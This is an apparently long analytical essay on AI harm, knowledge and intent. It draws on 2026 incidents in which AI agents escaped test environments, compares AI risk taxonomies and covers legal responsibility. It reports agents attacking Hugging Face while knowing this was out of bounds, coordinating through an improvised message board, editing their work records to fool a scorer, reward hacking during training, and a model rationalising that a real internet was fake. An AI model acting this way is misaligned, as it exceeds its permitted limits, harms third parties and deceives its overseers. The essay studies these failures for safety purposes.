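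In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions and that the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of care. This avoids the danger that a company might blame its model as it might blame a disobedient employee. But the functional tests are still useful. Even if "the agent knew" is only shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, a developer needs to find out whether a system stops when it learns that its target is real, because this determines whether better information would prevent the next attack.

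### Written reasoning as evidence

Most claims about these agents' states of mind are based on the reasoning they wrote while working, but the reasons a model writes down can differ from the ones it acts on.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are much older than those in the 2026 incidents, and the questions were short, whereas long tasks may force a model to write down more of what it is using. Still, if a thought is missing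 from a transcript, that is weak evidence that it played no part.

Something that does appear in a transcript can be stronger evidence, depending on what it is. The OpenAI agents wanted their recorded actions to look legitimate to the scorer, and some altered parts of those records. Wijk and colleagues found such changes, all of them small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts. But the agents showed no interest in tidying up their written reasoning, and one wondered whether anybody kept it. If an agent writes that it lacks permission in a place where it is not trying to impress anyone, it is probably representing that fact somehow. Otherwise it is hard to explain why it wrote the sentence, though the sentence could just echo similar ones in training and have no effect on what the agent does.

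An agent's excuse is less reliable evidence of what it believed than an admission. Mythos 5 could justify continuing only if the internet it was using was fake, and it concluded that it was, from evidence that suggested otherwise. People do this too, and even with a person it is hard to tell whether they came to believe the excuse. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the attempt to make models act as their developers intend. SC Media reports that Anthropic later attributed its models' harmful actions to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

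Asking a model afterwards adds little evidence about what it believed during an incident. When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.6 about the January incident, the model answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. It never said that the victim was probably an unrelated third party. These answers agree with its reasoning during the attack, but they might only show that the model finds the same explanation plausible when it sees the same facts again.

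### Whether information changed what the agents did

Behaviour is therefore the better guide to what the agents knew, and the internal research model is the clearest case. It attacked while the evidence was consistent with a simulation and stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. By the functional definition, it had believed that the target was simulated, and this belief affected what it did. One run cannot rule out other explanations, such as the attack having reached a dead end, but the model's written reason is consistent with its action.

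Opus 4.7 received similar information and kept going. In two of the four runs, it stopped believing that the company was simulated but wrongly decided that it must be a permitted target. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system and continued did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. By Anthropic's own account, this explains only those two runs. In the other two, the model seems to have known that the company was real and continued without justifying it as a permitted target. These runs most resemble the case of the cook who knows that the meat is spoiled, although the model had been told to attack something and had no instruction limiting it to particular targets.

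Mythos 5 said that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, which implies that it would have stopped if it had been convinced that the internet was real. The decisive test, which has yet to be run, would be for Anthropic to repeat the exercise in a sealed copy, giving the model stronger and stronger signs that it was on the real internet. If the model stopped at some point, it was mistaken in the original run, but if it found a new reason to continue each time, its belief that it was in a simulation was not what kept it going. Under the *Model Penal Code*, whether a human in this position had acted knowingly would also depend on whether they were really mistaken.

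At Hugging Face, what agents knew about permission affected their behaviour much less than what they knew about usefulness. Of the agents that wrote that the attack was out of scope, all but the few that refused or held back joined it anyway. Hundreds of agents dropped other work once an entry route had been shown to work. One coordinating agent appeared to lose interest when a search found no connection between Hugging Face and its exercise, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

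This fits the pattern in the numerical example. The agents deliberately broke in to get information or solutions, and nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. The agent that avoided deleting machines had even noticed a possible harm. They were more like the money-saving cook than the poisoner, but the break-in was itself wrong, so calling the damage a side effect excuses only part of what they did.

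OpenAI's agents were also wrong to think the attack would help them. Wijk and colleagues report that the scorer did not read the record of the agents' work, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the answer it already had. Anthropic's models, by contrast, were mostly wrong about whether their actions could hurt anyone. Correcting that mistake might stop a system that avoids harm, but correcting the OpenAI agents' mistake would stop a system only until it met a task for which breaking in really was useful.

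OpenAI later measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the brief instructions it uses for research and then with the instructions and software that customers' versions have. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the customer setup. Its longer instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, and many of the agents in July had already recognised that they were out of bounds. If the instructions caused the drop, those agents needed a reason to give weight to what they knew more than they needed new information. However, the experiment changed the software as well, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

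The presence of other agents may instead have encouraged agents to continue, since "Peers doing it" appears in the reasoning as a reason to do so. A researcher at OpenAI suggested that training in teamwork could have led agents to treat messages on the board as instructions. The spread through the board resembles an outbreak, but reading the messages was not enough to make an agent join, since the one agent that refused had read the same board as the others.

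### What the developers could have checked

Mary Mallon did not believe the doctors who told her the truth, whereas Claude accepted something false from the people in the best position to know. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular was aware of the open connection, and there is no evidence against this. But the evidence of the incidents had been in Anthropic's own records for months. It started looking through its transcripts on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. A fourth, which it found later, dated from January.

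Anthropic says it would have helped to test every route to the internet before an exercise began, watch the logs as it ran, and read more of the transcripts afterwards. It also thinks that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope, which would have taken a sentence or two. As in Haiti, the organisations involved held different parts of the information. Irregular had built the exercises, Anthropic's prompt described them to the model, and neither organisation had made sure that the description matched the exercises. The victims could not be relied on to raise the alarm either, because the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

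OpenAI had more warning. According to OpenAI's own chronology:

- By late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were again passing messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 4, heavy traffic from agents knocked out an internal service. Staff discovered the next day that agents had taken control of it, and they repaired the weaknesses they had found.
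- On July 7, the tests resumed. A new message board appeared the following day, and the attack on Hugging Face began within the week.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not know the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. That may well be true, but other employees had known about such boards for weeks. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to act sooner.

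OpenAI could also have checked what its training rewarded. When it reviewed past training runs after the attack, it found that models had earned rewards for solutions they reached by breaking out of a task's limits. In one run that contributed to the experimental model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. A system trained this way can learn to recognise a boundary and that crossing it is rewarded. ExploitGym had warned that many of its tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have removed tasks no model had ever solved, or told the agents that they could report a task as impossible and stop. A standing rule to halt any test in which isolated agents made contact would have ended the run on June 27, even if nobody in charge understood the messages.

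## How AI risk classifications treat knowledge and intent

OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's differed in what they knew about their targets, but some classifications of AI risk ignore this difference. An older classification of catastrophes is based only on whether anyone meant to do harm. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees warned of both "error" and "terror" from new technology. The philosopher Émile Torres later used the same terms for people who might cause a global catastrophe by accident or on purpose.

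Rees also bet that an instance of "bioerror" or "bioterror" beginning by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties. COVID-19 has killed millions, but it counts towards his bet only if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute. If it passed to people from a wild animal, the pandemic fits neither category. The two categories also have no clear place for someone who foresees harm and accepts it. The cook who serves spoiled meat to save money knows that it is spoiled, but he isn't trying to hurt the children.

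### Google DeepMind and the meaning of "knowingly"

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They describe four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
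- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that it will. For example, a system that runs a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** the harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

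They do not offer this as a strict classification, because the areas overlap and do not cover every risk. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such cases they recommend combining the precautions for each area.

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" to separate misalignment from mistakes, and they define it very broadly. A system "knows" why its output is harmful if the reason is "intrinsic", meaning that the system could in principle predict it. The reason must then be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it, but the system need not be able to put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's activations, to detect the reason. An "extrinsic" reason lies in circumstances that the system has not been told about.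 For example, a chatbot makes a mistake if it tells a normally funny joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

By this test, a system that rejects loan applicants from a minority group because of a statistical bias is misaligned, even if it doesn't aim to discriminate. A similar test for people would give the odd result that Mary Mallon "knew" about her typhoid before 1907, because a laboratory could have found the bacteria in her stools.

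The definition makes more sense as a guide to where a developer should look. Developers can find an intrinsic reason by examining the system, but to find an extrinsic one they have to study the place where people use it. Overseers who knew everything the system "knew" about an output, and judged it correctly, could rule out misalignment, but they could still miss a mistake, such as a new chemical compound with destructive properties that the system had no way to predict.

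It is still hard to tell a mistake from misalignment. Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is a system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and suggested putting glue on pizza. But if the system would have answered, when asked, that people should not eat glue, it already had the information that should have stopped it, and by their own test the advice might count as misalignment.

### The MIT repository and expected outcomes

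In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which separated dangers people create on purpose from those they create by mistake. The table gives the results for the 1,480 risks they could code.

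| Question | Class | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 38% |
| | AI | 42% |
| | Other | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 35% |
| | Other | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment | 13% |
| | After deployment | 62% |
| | Other | 25% |

These are shares of entries in published frameworks, so they do not measure how likely or how severe each kind of risk is. The even split on intent also does not hold for humans and AI separately. In the repository's more detailed results, about 23% of the risks are caused intentionally by humans and 9% unintentionally, while about 8% are caused intentionally by AI systems and 20% unintentionally. (These totals are slightly low because the detailed results omit shares under 2%.) Writers on AI risk mostly describe humans as expecting the harm they cause and AI systems as not expecting it. The attack on Hugging Face, in which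 agents knew they were breaking in, belongs to the smaller group of intentional risks from AI.

Most of the attack at Hugging Face also happened before deployment, which is true of only 13% of the collected risks. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users, and not just its developers, are using it, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to risks after deployment may hide dangers in development.

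The AI Risk Repository classifies a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". This definition covers both the outcomes an agent aims at and those it only foresees. The poisoner wants the children to be ill, and the cook who is saving money only foresees it. Both expect the illness, so it counts as intentional in both cases. The data leak in the numerical example would also count as intentional, since the agent foresees it without aiming at it.

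The reckless cook thinks that someone might fall ill but probably won't. Because he does not expect the illness, his conduct is classed as unintentional, like that of the careful cook who relied on a misleading label. So is the conduct of a man who knows he has untreated HIV, says nothing and does not use a condom, because his partner is unlikely to catch the virus on any one occasion. The boundary between intentional and unintentional therefore falls between knowledge and recklessness, where Shen and colleagues' participants could not reliably tell one scenario from another.

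The definition is coarse because many frameworks describe a risk in only a sentence or two, without specifying whether the harm was intended or a side effect. Slattery and colleagues followed the published wording instead of guessing, and even with only two main classes they had to put 30% of the risks under "other". A finer division would probably have raised that share. One person coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way.

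### Critch and Russell and the expectations of creators

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell classify harm to whole societies by who is accountable for it. Their method comes from safety engineers, who list the ways a machine can fail by asking a series of questions that cover every possibility. Critch and Russell put these questions in order:

1. Was one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
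2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, the type is "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, the type is state weaponization, and if not, criminal weaponization.

Critch and Russell illustrate most of the types with invented stories. In the story for "bigger than expected", a company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks onto the internet. In the story for "worse than expected", an email assistant gets more approval from users when it makes them nervous, so it gradually teaches them to distrust one another. In the story for "wilful indifference", a company's automated experiments create problems that only its own products can solve.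 Some employees object, but an outside audit of the opaque system is inconclusive, and the company carries on.

Unlike the repository, this scheme separates purpose from foresight. It also requires only a substantial risk for wilful indifference, so the reckless cook is in the same class as the money-saving one. But Critch and Russell classify harm by what the creators expected, not by what they should have expected. The categories have no equivalent of negligence or culpable ignorance, so a company that ignored obvious warnings and one that took every reasonable care can both produce harm that is "bigger than expected".

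They also don't depend on what users or AI systems know. If a criminal uses a company's model to attack a hospital and the company intended no harm, the type depends on what the company expected, unless the criminal altered the model enough to count as one of its creators.

### Malfunctions in the international report

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Its risk classification is the simplest of the four. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists three categories: malicious use, in which someone intentionally causes harm with AI; malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside their intended limits; and systemic risks, which are broader harms from widespread use.

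The malfunctions category covers very different problems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* lists misleading information as an example, while IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* includes possible loss of control. A chatbot that gives the wrong date and an agent that deliberately evades its overseers are therefore in the same category. People who use the scheme don't have to decide what an AI system knows, but the scheme then leaves out that knowledge, which affects which precautions will work.

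An automated label on the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes the breaches to a "malfunction" caused by misconfigured test environments. (The OECD does not treat these labels as its official view.) The environments were misconfigured, but in two runs Opus 4.7 seems to have known that its target was a real company.

### The same cases in four schemes

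All four schemes are about AI, so they need some adapting to apply to disease. In the table, a human carrier stands in for the AI system under the DeepMind and international report schemes, and for the AI's creators under Critch and Russell's. Critch and Russell's scheme also covers only harm to a whole society, so the table shows how it would classify the same conduct if the harm were that large.

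| Case | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Critch and Russell | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virus mutates and spreads more easily | No area fits | Other | No type fits | No category fits |
| Mallon cooks before 1907 | Mistake, in the ordinary sense of "know" | Human, unintentional | Bigger than expected | Malfunction |
| A man knows he has HIV, says nothing and infects a partner | Misalignment | Human, unintentional | Wilful indifference | Malfunction |
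| Sewage from the UN camp starts an epidemic | Mistake | Human, unintentional | Bigger than expected, or diffusion of responsibility | Malfunction |
| A model picks up a harmful tendency from lists of numbers | Misalignment | Human or AI, unintentional | Worse than expected | Malfunction |
| Mythos 5 publishes harmful software on what it thinks is a fake internet | Mistake or misalignment | AI, unintentional | Bigger than expected | Malfunction |
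| Agents break into Hugging Face, knowing it is out of bounds | Misalignment | AI, intentional | Bigger than expected | Malfunction |
| A criminal uses a company's model to attack a hospital | Misuse | Human, intentional | Depends on what the company expected | Malicious use |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Haiti epidemic may not count as a structural risk, because Shah and colleagues reserve that area for harms that no single change would have prevented, and repairing the camp's pipes might have prevented the epidemic. But it resembles a structural risk in that so many people each knew only part of the danger.

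The two AI companies' incidents are the same type under Critch and Russell's scheme, because neither company expected a test to have a major impact on anyone outside. No further questions apply in that case, so OpenAI's earlier warnings about message boards and unauthorised internet access do not change the type.

### Processes without goals

The mutating virus is the hardest case to classify. Slattery and colleagues define both intentional and unintentional outcomes in terms of "pursuing a goal", and a virus has no goal. The repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, does include causes that are neither human nor AI, under "some other reason".

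This problem matters because blind processes also occur outside biology. Critch and Russell describe how share-trading programs from many companies interacted in the "flash crash" of 2010 and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. Nobody aimed to cause the crash, though each program had a goal. Critch and Russell would call the crash diffusion of responsibility. It also fits Shah and colleagues' short definition of a structural risk, but not their longer one, which requires the cause to act slowly enough that there is plenty of time to counteract it.

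Subliminal learning is also hard to classify. The harmful tendency can pass to the student blindly, but it is then inside the student, where a probe might detect it, and it came from faulty training data. Shah and colleagues' definition therefore places the AI case most like an infection among systems that do harm knowingly.

### Sincere belief and suspicion

Shah and colleagues also consider an AI system that trades shares. Its training rewards it for making money and penalises it for being caught trading on inside information. This could favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraud. They count the system as misaligned despite its sincerity. Slattery and colleagues would class the fraud as intentional if the system expected it and unintentional if it had forgotten.

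Mallon was also sincere, but she was wrong about whether she carried typhoid. The trading system may have all the facts and be wrong about what is acceptable. More information might have changed Mallon's behaviour if she had trusted its source, but it would not change the system's. Checking whether the system is lying would not help either, because it would describe its trades honestly and an overseer would still have to recognise what was wrong with them. If the system had forgotten the fraud, its honest account would also be incomplete.

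When an agent only suspects that its target is real, the classification also depends on whether one considers a single run or a whole series. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its target is real and attacks anyway. Harm to a real company is not the expected outcome of that run, so Slattery and colleagues would call any such harm unintentional. But if the estimate is right, 1,000 such runs would hit about 50 real targets, and a developer who knew this would expect real break-ins.

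Critch and Russell's phrase "substantial risk" covers suspicion better, but only the creators' suspicion. Shah and colleagues set no threshold of probability, so even a faint suspicion that a probe could detect inside the system would arguably make the reason for the harm intrinsic. Mythos 5 therefore has two entries in the table. Anthropic had told it that the internet was simulated, which points to a mistake, but it had also noticed and explained away evidence that the internet was real.

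### How severe unintended harm can be

Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of their detailed plans. By severe harm they mean an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. They give two main reasons. The first is that the defences people already need against attackers should also be strong enough to stop accidents. The second is that safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely in settings where accidents are the main concern, such as industry. They add that such harm is unlikely partly because the bar for calling it severe is so high.

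Anderson's contrast between Satan's computer and Murphy's is another reason to agree with them, because an adversary can seek out the worst combination of circumstances, while an accident hits it only by chance.

But a defence against attackers does not always protect against mistakes. A locked laboratory keeps out both thieves and visitors who might wander in. Background checks on staff may exclude a terrorist, but they won't stop a trustworthy scientist from dropping a flask. Shah and colleagues' precautions against misuse include limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, who can still make mistakes.

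Accidents also have far more chances to happen than attacks. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year and one in 1,000 causes a disaster, while well-meaning users take 100 million actions a year and one in 100 million accidentally causes an equally severe disaster. On average, attackers would cause 0.1 disasters a year and well-meaning users would cause one, even though each attack is 100,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as an ordinary action.

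The safety engineering record is less reassuring than it sounds. If the annual chance of a severe accident were 5%, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would still be about 8% (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The record is evidence about AI misuse only if private misuse also caused few or no disasters of the same size in those 50 years, and in that case it cannot show whether accidents or misuse are more likely.

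Pandemics are the main evidence that severe harm does not require an adversary. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and nobody planned it. People have also deliberately killed tens of millions in wars, so the pandemic does not prove that unintended harm is generally worse. Shah and colleagues could also reply that a natural pandemic is not a mistake, because no agent started it by making a wrong decision.

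Haiti is a better test, because a sewage leak from one camp led to more than 9,000 deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1977 may be better still. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which suggests that it had been kept in a freezer since then. Many researchers suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. A common estimate is that the pandemic killed about 700,000 people. Shah and colleagues give no number for severe harm, so it is unclear whether this would qualify. But both cases show how a small error can do enormous damage when what escapes can copy itself, whereas the damage in most industrial accidents is limited by how much fuel or poison was on the site.

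Shah and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider severe harm from mistakes most plausible in military uses, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks, and in scientific research. Their research example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. If scientists had not already issued a warning, an AI system might have developed it without understanding the danger.

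They suggest three precautions for cases that need more assurance: keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking each action with a separate safety system before it takes effect, and deploying in stages. The first works well for nuclear weapons, because everyone knows the stakes beforehand, but less well for research, where the danger may be something nobody has discovered yet. This limitation matters more as AI systems do more research.

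The comparison also depends on how Shah and colleagues define a mistake. They classify harm that develops slowly through many organisations as structural, and harm from a hidden bias or bad training data as misalignment, even if no person or system was aware of it. Mistakes are what remains. Severe harm from such a narrow class may well be unlikely, but that does not mean it will usually come from someone who intends it, or from a system that knows about it in the ordinary sense.

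### Intent, knowledge or remedy

Sorting by intent is useful when someone might look for a way around a precaution. A criminal who cannot get instructions from one chatbot will try another, unlike a user who receives bad advice by accident. But intent alone would not separate Anthropic's incidents from OpenAI's, because neither company meant its models to attack anyone and the models apparently did not aim to hurt their victims.

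Knowledge separates them better, because many of OpenAI's agents knew where the boundary was and Claude mostly did not. But investigators often cannot establish what a system knew, and each scheme sets a different standard for knowing.

Shah and colleagues sort risks mainly by remedy, which is the most direct approach for a developer who wants to prevent harm. However, a developer has to understand a failure before knowing which remedy will work, so sorting by remedy cannot replace questions about knowledge and intent. A remedy for one kind of risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI have this problem. A powerful system with the wrong goals might try to take control from humans, because power is useful for almost any goal. A system that faithfully pursues its users' goals avoids this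 danger but gives enormous power to a user with bad goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is inevitable. They recommend good governance and methods of AI control, which limit what a system can do even if it is misaligned. These limits also work without anyone first establishing what the system knows. A properly sealed network would have stopped both Claude and OpenAI's agents from reaching real companies.

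It therefore makes sense to choose the first precautions by what would remedy the harm, starting with those that work regardless of what the system knows. It also makes sense to keep a separate record of the system's knowledge for each incident, including what information it had, what it appeared to conclude, and whether it changed course when the evidence changed.

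## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. He wanted to expose weak security and did not mean to disable any computers, but many crashed. The courts had to decide whether he was guilty of a crime even though he had not intended the damage. The question is harder when a company's AI agent breaks into a computer, because the company may not have intended even the break-in.

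### The Morris worm

A program that spreads in this way is called a worm. Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and make the worm easier to detect, according to the Second Circuit federal appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991). So the worm first checked whether a computer already had a copy, and if the computer reported that it did, the worm usually moved on. But a programmer could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely report a copy. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

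Once every computer in reach had the worm, each copy produced a new one for every seven checks it made. Computers were typically shut down every week or two, which killed the copies on them. If a copy made seven checks in that time, it would produce one new copy on average and the total would stay level. If it made 70, it would produce ten, and each of those would produce ten more. In epidemiological terms, Morris had underestimated his worm's reproduction number.

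GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by congressional investigators, found that the Morris worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, about a tenth of the network. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it. The worm did no permanent damage, though the investigators warned that a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

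A 1986 law made it a crime to "intentionally" access certain computers without authorization and thereby prevent others from using them, if the loss came to $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, and a congressional committee's description of the offence as "malicious damage" gave him some support. The judges gave more weight to a change in the wording. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, whereas the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

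Under the *Model Penal Code*, Morris was arguably reckless about the damage, because he had thought of the danger and tried to limit it. The 1986 law did not require even recklessness about the damage. Later defendants also argued that they had intended the access but not the damage, and Kerr (2003) cites a 1996 case in which an appeal court rejected this argument. Congress has since divided the offence into three, depending on whether the intruder caused the damage intentionally, recklessly, or without intent or recklessness.

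All three versions still require that somebody intended to do something. Anthropic and OpenAI did not intend their agents to enter strangers' systems in 2026, so neither company would be guilty under the rule in Morris's case.

### A gap, or too many people to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its maker may be unable to predict it. In that case, both the maker and the user lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. The machine cannot be responsible in their place, because a machine cannot deserve blame.

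Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025). He thinks that many people are responsible when AI causes harm, and that the real difficulty is dealing with so many of them.

The staff of an AI company can be reckless or negligent without foreseeing that an agent will attack a particular business. It is enough that they know agents of this kind sometimes leave their test environment, just as a cook who notices a smell need not know which child will fall ill. Matthias is right that nobody may be to blame if the harm was unforeseeable and everyone took care, but that can also happen without AI, as it did with the cook whose meat had a misleading label. This gap in responsibility shrinks as companies learn what their systems tend to do.

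Kiener's description fits the incidents of 2026 better, since different people trained the models, built the tests, wrote the prompts and decided whether to stop. But when many people are responsible, each can blame the others, as happened after the cholera outbreak in Haiti. Many courts have a remedy for this when the claim is for money. If ten parties are each partly at fault for a $1 million loss, the victim may be able to collect the whole sum from one of them, who must then recover shares from the other nine. This remedy doesn't work for blame, because one person cannot deserve the blame that belongs to the other nine.

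### Judging the people behind the system

Ayres and Balkin hold that AI programs have no intentions. They point out that many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company could avoid liability by giving a job to a program instead of a person. To prevent this, they would hold the people who design, train and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, because using a machine should not reduce the care anyone owes. For example, a company that offers financial advice through an AI system would owe its clients the same care as a human adviser would.

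Ayres and Balkin's main example is a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Ayres and Balkin think this test makes no sense for a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a defective product and would look at whether its designers chose the training data carefully, tested the system, filtered its output and warned users.

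They also explain why courts often consider a human defendant's state of mind. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stop saying true and useful things, so the law protects them unless their state of mind was guilty. This reasoning doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be scared out of speaking.

Fear of lawsuits might still lead a company to make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians and corruption, and users would lose accurate answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that American law does not excuse a deliberate lie about a public figure merely because listeners wanted to hear it, so listeners' interests do not justify a standard based on state of mind. They also require only reasonable precautions, not a perfect system, which makes the burden manageable. A chatbot company would still face a stricter standard than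 a journalist who published the same sentence, even though readers have an interest in hearing from both.

Victims can still lose under an objective standard. Ayres and Balkin cite the case of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone knowledge or recklessness, and the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it.

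### Intent without a person

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can treat some of what AI systems do as intentional without deciding whether the systems have minds. Courts already do something similar with people. In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds of their own.

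Gervais and Nay propose five factors for courts to consider:

- how much the system does on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- whether people use it in a risky setting, such as health care or conversations with children.

Whether conduct counts as intentional could depend on the legal purpose, so the same conduct might qualify in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

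Gervais and Nay support the second factor with an experiment in which agents met a series of failures. In 50 trials, no agent drifted from its goal. Drifting could still be uncommon rather than absent, because a true rate of 6% would produce no cases in 50 trials about one time in 22 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). In a second experiment, agents negotiating contracts invented budget limits. Gervais and Nay conclude that a company that sends out such an agent should expect it to bluff and should bear the consequences. The experiments need independent repetition, partly because an AI program designed, ran and first evaluated them with little human steering.

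Gervais and Nay argue that this would not effectively make AI systems legal persons. A legal person has rights and duties across the whole of the law, whereas they would decide whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional one legal question at a time. The system would gain no right to own property or sue, and the company would be liable for the harm, much as an employer is liable for what its employees do at work.

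This answers the worry about personhood, but the word "intent" remains puzzling because only the first two factors concern anything like a purpose. If a system is hard to explain, that is a good reason to require less proof from victims, but it isn't evidence that the system was trying to do something. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors do not establish intent in the ordinary sense. They want the label because many existing rules require intent, and because it stops a company from using its system's independence as an excuse. Ayres and Balkin would reach many of the same results, since they too would presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does.

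Gervais and Nay are more cautious about punishment. They would look for recklessness in the people who released the system. If a company deliberately avoids testing how a system behaves under stress, a court might infer that the company knew of the risk.

### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose putting legal duties on the AI agent itself. They are mainly concerned about "AI henchmen", future agents that would serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that helps those users. They worry especially about governments using such agents. A human official may refuse an illegal order, but an AI henchman would obey it, and the threat of damages is a weak safeguard because the law often shields officials and the state from lawsuits. They want agents used by governments to be designed to refuse illegal orders, with proof of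 this required before use.

They argue that any system that can read a law, reason about it and change its behaviour can have a duty to obey it, but they do not propose to give agents rights. They write that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

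Most crimes involve a state of mind, so these duties may seem empty if agents have none. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many legal states of mind can be understood by their function, and that courts usually have to infer a person's state of mind from evidence. An agent might count as "knowing" whatever information it received during a task, for instance, and its written reasoning could show what it expected to happen. This reasoning is incomplete evidence, since models often leave out what influenced them.

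Another difficulty is that software cannot be punished as people can. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that human agents who misbehave can face fines and prison, while software cannot. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead have developers build agents that obey the law, and would penalise people who built or used agents that did not. Whether developers can reliably build such agents is unsettled. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of bounds but carried it out anyway.

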